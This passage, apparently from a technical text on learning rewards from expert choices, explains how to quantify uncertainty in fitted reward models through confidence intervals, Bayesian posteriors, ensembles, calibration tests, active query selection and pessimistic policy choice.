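Another reply is to accept the conclusion and add an assumption. When we call someone an expert, we already assume that they pick good options more often than bad ones, which excludes the negative inverse temperature and the empty habit. The limits that Kim and colleagues ask for are more precise assumptions of the same kind. Such assumptions are often reasonable, but they need support from something other than the picks. A hospital could check whether a supposed expert's patients recover more often, though it would first have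 to decide that the physician should aim for recovery.

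## How certain the fitted reward is

Even when our assumptions about the expert are correct, two kinds of uncertainty remain. One is noise in the expert's picks, or *aleatoric* uncertainty. If an expert picks A over B 70% of the time, our best prediction will be wrong about 30% of the time, however much data we have. The other is our ignorance of the rewards, or *epistemic* uncertainty, which shrinks as we collect more picks.

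### Two reasons for a probability of one half

Suppose a reward model predicts that an expert picks answer A over answer B with probability 0.5. The expert may have compared them a thousand times and picked each half the time, in which case their rewards are almost certainly close to equal. Or the expert may never have compared them, and we know only that one reward is 3 higher than the other. The answer with the higher reward would then win 95% of the time, but since we don't know which one it is, we average 0.95 and 0.05 and get 0.5 again.

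If the expert makes one more pick and chooses A, the predicted probability of A in the next comparison stays at 0.5 in the first case but rises to 0.91 in the second, where A is now very probably the better answer.

The entropy of the prediction is ln 2, or 0.69, in both cases. In the second case, an entropy of 0.19 would remain if we knew which answer was better. The difference, 0.50, is the *expected information gain*, the amount we expect to learn about the rewards from the next pick. This gain is practically zero in the first case.

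### The curvature of the log-likelihood

If A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimate of A's lead in reward is ln(7/3), or 0.85. This estimate is more precise when the log-likelihood falls more sharply on either side of its peak. With n comparisons and a fitted probability p that A wins, the curvature at the peak is −np(1 − p), which here is −10 × 0.7 × 0.3 = −2.1. In large samples, the standard error is approximately one divided by the square root of the curvature's absolute value, which here is 1/√2.1, or 0.69.

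An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −0.51 to 2.20, which corresponds to a probability of 0.38 to 0.90 that A wins. With 70 wins in 100 comparisons, the probability interval would narrow to 0.60 to 0.78, but the best estimate of the probability that A is picked next would still be 0.7.

With several options, the curvature is a matrix and the interval becomes a region. Suppose an expert picks 100 times from A, B and C, and the fitted rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Inverting the matrix gives standard errors of 0.36 for A's lead over C, as before, and 0.39 for B's lead over C. Both leads depend on C's reward, which is poorly known because the expert picked C only about nine times, so the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.80. The standard error of A's lead over B is only 0.24.

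If Δa and Δb are the distances of A's and B's leads over C from their fitted values, the 95% confidence region is

100 × (0.223 Δa² − 0.326 Δa Δb + 0.185 Δb²) ≤ 5.99

This is a tilted ellipse. The pair of leads 2.6 and 1.6 gives 2.9 on the left-hand side, so it is inside. The pair 2.6 and 0.4 gives 26, so it is far outside, although each lead lies within its own 95% interval.

Comparing separate intervals can mislead us, because they can overlap even when we can tell which answer is better. With C's reward fixed at 0, A's interval is 1.30 to 2.70 and B's is 0.24 to 1.76. These overlap, but the interval for A's lead over B is 0.54 to 1.46, which excludes zero.

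For rewards that are linear in features, let z be the difference between two answers' features. The matrix is then

H = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ

where the sum runs over the recorded comparisons. The variance of the reward gap for a new pair with feature difference z is zᵀH⁻¹z. It is large if the data contain few comparisons that test the same combination of features.

### Bayesian posteriors

If A wins all ten comparisons, its estimated lead is infinite, so the curvature gives no usable interval. A prior distribution solves this problem, as regularisation does. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the *posterior* distribution. With a Gaussian prior for A's lead with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the posterior peaks at 2.65.

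The *Laplace approximation* replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on this peak, using the curvature there to set its spread. The data contribute 0.62 to the curvature and the prior 0.25, so the standard deviation is 1.07 and the 95% interval is about 0.5 to 4.8. Averaging over this Gaussian gives A a 90% chance of winning the next comparison, compared with 93% at the peak. The result depends on the prior, and a prior standard deviation of 4 would move the peak to about 3.7.

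The full curvature matrix is too big to compute for large neural networks, so researchers often apply the approximation only to the last layer. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring the uncertainty of reward models, follows earlier work and also leaves out the factors p(1 − p), which makes the matrix easier to update. Since these factors are at most 1/4, omitting them makes the standard deviations too small by at least a factor of two when there is plenty of data. The analyst must then widen the intervals by a suitable multiple.

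A *Gaussian process* puts the prior on the reward function itself. Any finite set of rewards has a joint Gaussian distribution, and a formula called the kernel makes the rewards of similar options strongly correlated. Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate this with a simulated person who compares room temperatures. Their kernel gives the rewards of 18 and 19 degrees a prior correlation of 0.80, and those of 18 and 20 degrees 0.41. After 19 comparisons, none involving 18 degrees, it was unclear under the model whether the person preferred 20 degrees to 18. After 40 comparisons, which still did not include that pair, it was almost certain that they did. The simulated person never made mistakes, so all the uncertainty came from ignorance of the reward function.

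### One posterior from several kinds of feedback

If different kinds of feedback depend on the same reward function, we can multiply their likelihoods to get a single posterior. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) does this for comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. It uses the Bradley-Terry model for comparisons and a Boltzmann-rational expert for demonstrations. It assumes that a rating depends on which of several thresholds a noisy total reward exceeds, and that a supervisor is more likely to stop the agent the further its actions fall short of the best ones.

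The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so the method approximates it with *variational inference*. A neural network outputs a mean and a spread for the reward of each action in each state. Training increases the average log-likelihood of the feedback under these distributions, minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The individual rewards are drawn independently, so the method cannot represent correlated errors like those in the tilted ellipse.

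In a small grid world, demonstrations made the reward fairly certain along the expert's path but left it uncertain elsewhere. Stops identified bad regions but gave little information about where to go. Over ten runs in each of six simulated environments, policies trained on all four kinds of feedback together were the best or nearly the best in four environments. On a simulated lunar landing, demonstrations alone did better. Training took about 5 seconds in the grid worlds, compared with about 155 seconds for a method that samples from the posterior.

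Part of the benefit came from having more data. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount of feedback fixed, one informative kind of feedback often beat a mixture in the grid worlds, though mixtures did at least as well in the other environments. All the feedback was simulated, and the main experiments measured the quality of the policies and average rewards, not whether the intervals contained the true rewards.

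### Ensembles

An *ensemble* consists of several reward models trained with different random starting points, and sometimes on different random samples of the data. The standard deviation of their scores for an answer is a measure of uncertainty. To save computation, engineers often share one language model across the ensemble and train only a small network on top of it for each member.

Comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward, so models that make the same predictions can give different scores. For example, if one model gives answers A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and another gives them 12, 11 and 10, the standard deviation across the two models is about 7 for every answer. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that keeps rewards centred near zero. A second penalty keeps each small network close to its own random starting point so that the networks do not become too similar.

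Agreement among the members of an ensemble is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges, because the members all learn from the same picks. If annotators consistently mistake confidence for accuracy, all the members can learn the same mistake.

### Testing the stated uncertainty

A model is *calibrated* if events it gives a probability of 0.8 happen about 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers group predictions by probability and compare each group's average probability with how often the events happened. The *expected calibration error* is the average absolute difference between the two, weighted by group size.

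*RewardUQ* trained several kinds of ensemble and a Bayesian last layer on about 62,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. For the two language models whose calibration it examined in detail, the errors were below 0.1 for the predicted probabilities and below 0.01 for the interval bounds. The result for the bounds is less impressive than it looks because the measure penalises only intervals that are too narrow, so an interval from 0 to 1 would get a perfect score.

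No method was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. RewardBench comes from a different source than the training comparisons, so it partly tests the methods on new material. But the main results do not show whether the intervals widen as the inputs become less familiar.

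*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) sets the width of its intervals using a separate calibration set of answers with known scores. For each answer, it finds the narrowest of a series of nested intervals that contains the score. With 99 calibration answers and a target of 90%, it would choose the 90th narrowest and use the same setting for new answers. The standard guarantee is that at least 90% of new scores fall inside their intervals if the new answers come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Training a language model on the fitted reward breaks this condition because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the model starts to produce answers that were rare or absent in the original data.

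*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead trains the reward model to output a probability for each score from 1 to 9. The predicted probability that an expert prefers A to B is the probability that A's score is higher, as in a random utility model. A further training step uses labels of good, normal or bad to steer the scores towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. On RewardBench, the calibration error for these three levels fell from 26.7% for the original language model to 10.6% after training on comparisons and 5.2% with the quality labels. Some of the last improvement is to be expected, because the test used the same three levels as the quality labels.

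The paper uses the spread of the scores both to measure the model's confidence and to represent disagreement between annotators. If an answer has a 50% chance of a 1 and a 50% chance of a 9, we can't tell whether annotators disagree or the model has seen too little data. The likelihood also counts only strict wins, so if the model were certain that both answers deserved a 5, any recorded pick would have probability zero. For two equally good answers, a perfect fit could give A a 5 every time and split B evenly between 1 and 9, although the picks give no evidence that B is more uncertain.

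### Confidence intervals for experts who plan ahead

When experts act over several steps, we often want an interval for the effect of a change in policy rather than for each reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) starts, like GenPQR, from the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities. Used as the reward, this logarithm gives the correct difference in value between two policies in the same environment with the same discount factor.

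Estimating these probabilities with machine learning introduces bias, which the method corrects. Suppose a classifier estimates that the expert picks C 12% of the time, but the true figure is 9%. The estimated stand-in reward is ln 0.12 = −2.12, while the correct value is ln 0.09 = −2.41. To correct the estimate, we take records not used to train the classifier, divide the share in which the expert picked C by 0.12, and subtract 1. With plenty of records, this gives about 0.09/0.12 − 1 = −0.25. Adding this to −2.12 gives a corrected estimate of −2.37.

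When decisions span several steps, the correction also accounts for errors in the estimated long-run values. It gives more weight to states and actions that the new policy reaches more often than the expert did. The remaining bias depends on squares and products of the original errors, so it becomes negligible if those errors shrink fast enough. The standard error is calculated from how much the corrected contributions vary between trajectories.

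In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy and from 0.064 to 0.009 for an expert who adapts to a new set of options. Across sample sizes, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 90% to 97% of the simulated data sets.

The method was also applied to 731 episodes of illness among American workers in 1987, who decided each day whether to work and whether to see a physician. With a discount factor of 0.90, ruling out visits on the first three days would reduce the expected discounted number of visits per episode by 0.225 (interval 0.198 to 0.251).

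The same restriction raised the estimated value of the workers' choices by 0.38, with an interval of 0.31 to 0.46. This does not mean the workers would be better off, because the calculation leaves out the noise terms, which in the Gumbel model are part of what people gain from choosing. If we include them, removing an option can never make anyone in the model better off.

### Choosing the next question

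We can also use uncertainty to decide what to ask the expert next. A common rule, *D-optimality*, is to ask for the comparison that shrinks the volume of the confidence region most. Asking about a pair multiplies the determinant of the curvature matrix by 1 + p(1 − p)v, where v is the current variance of the reward gap. The table shows this rule applied after the 100 picks from A, B and C.

| Next comparison | p(1 − p) | Variance v | Increase in determinant |
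|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.197 | 0.056 | 1.1% |
| A and C | 0.105 | 0.126 | 1.3% |
| B and C | 0.197 | 0.152 | 3.0% |

The rule chooses B and C. The result of comparing A and B is just as hard to predict, but we already know more about that gap. *Predictive entropy*, another rule that Liu and colleagues list, measures only how unpredictable the result is, so it would score both comparisons equally. In the example at the start of this section, it could waste questions on two answers we already know are equally good.

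D-optimality also has a limitation when we only want to find the best answer, because C's exact reward then hardly matters and comparing A with B again may be more useful.

How much a comparison reveals about the reward gap also depends on the annotator. If an annotator has inverse temperature β, one comparison provides β²p(1 − p) units of information about the gap. When two answers are equally good, an annotator with β = 2 provides four times as much information as one with β = 1. But for A and C, whose rewards differ by 2, the annotator with β = 2 provides only 0.07 units, compared with 0.10 for the other, because an annotator who almost always picks A reveals little about the size of its lead. This calculation assumes we know each annotator's β.

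When questions are chosen based on earlier answers, the records are dependent, so the usual formulas for standard errors may no longer apply. Liu and colleagues say that valid inference with such data, varied prompts and dissimilar annotators is a largely open problem.

### Pessimism

Choosing the option with the highest fitted reward tends to select options whose rewards we have overestimated. If 100 answers are equally good and their fitted rewards have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest fitted reward will be about 1.25 too high on average.

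More comparisons may not fix this if they involve the wrong options. Suppose an expert compares A with B thousands of times but compares A with a new answer, D, only once. If A's true reward is 1 higher than D's, D has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If D wins, maximum likelihood gives it the highest reward the model allows, and we choose D. The expected loss is therefore 0.27, no matter how often the expert compares A with B.

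A *pessimistic* method judges each policy by its lowest expected reward over the confidence region, then chooses the policy with the highest such value. If D wins its only comparison and we use the earlier prior with a standard deviation of 2, the approximate interval for D's lead over A is −1.9 to 4.0. Measured relative to A, D's worst case is −1.9 and A's is 0, so we keep A.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove a general result of this kind for linear rewards. They construct a problem in which acting on the maximum likelihood reward loses at least a fixed amount on average, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows, provided they cover the features of the best policy well. If D were the best answer, a pessimistic method would miss it until the expert had compared it more often. Wide uncertainty about D is therefore a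 reason to ask the expert about it before using it.

For language models, a simpler version subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each answer's reward. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which Bayesian reward models reduced over-optimisation when a system generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. Such penalties help only where the estimated uncertainty is high for rewards that may be wrong.

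### When the choice model is wrong

Confidence intervals and posteriors describe uncertainty about the rewards, assuming the chosen model is correct. If the model is wrong, then as data accumulates the estimates converge on the rewards that fit best under the wrong assumptions, and the intervals shrink around them.

Treating repeated picks by one person as independent also makes the intervals too narrow. Suppose ten physicians each compare A and B 100 times, and seven always pick A while three always pick B. If we treat these as 1,000 independent picks, the standard error of A's 70% share is 1.4 percentage points. But we have observed only ten physicians, so the standard error for physicians in general is about 14 points. Calculating it from the variation between physicians corrects the intervals but not any bias in the fitted rewards.

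Baur and colleagues tested whether combining demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops makes learned policies less sensitive to wrong assumptions about noise. In the grid worlds, when the assumptions were wrong for comparisons, ratings or stops, policies trained on all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90% of their performance, while policies trained on only the affected kind sometimes kept as little as 10%. When the assumptions were wrong for demonstrations, policies trained on all four kinds kept only 38% to 50% in the two environments reported in detail.

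An analyst can also refit the reward under different assumptions and check whether the results change by more than the intervals suggest. In the study of sick workers, van der Laan and colleagues fixed the reward of working without seeing a physician at 0. With a discount factor of 0.90, the reward of staying home without a visit on the first day was 0.18 (interval −0.08 to 0.43). With a discount factor of 0.99, it was 0.86 (interval 0.35 to 1.37). Each interval was calculated as if its discount factor were correct, so neither includes the uncertainty about how far ahead the workers planned.
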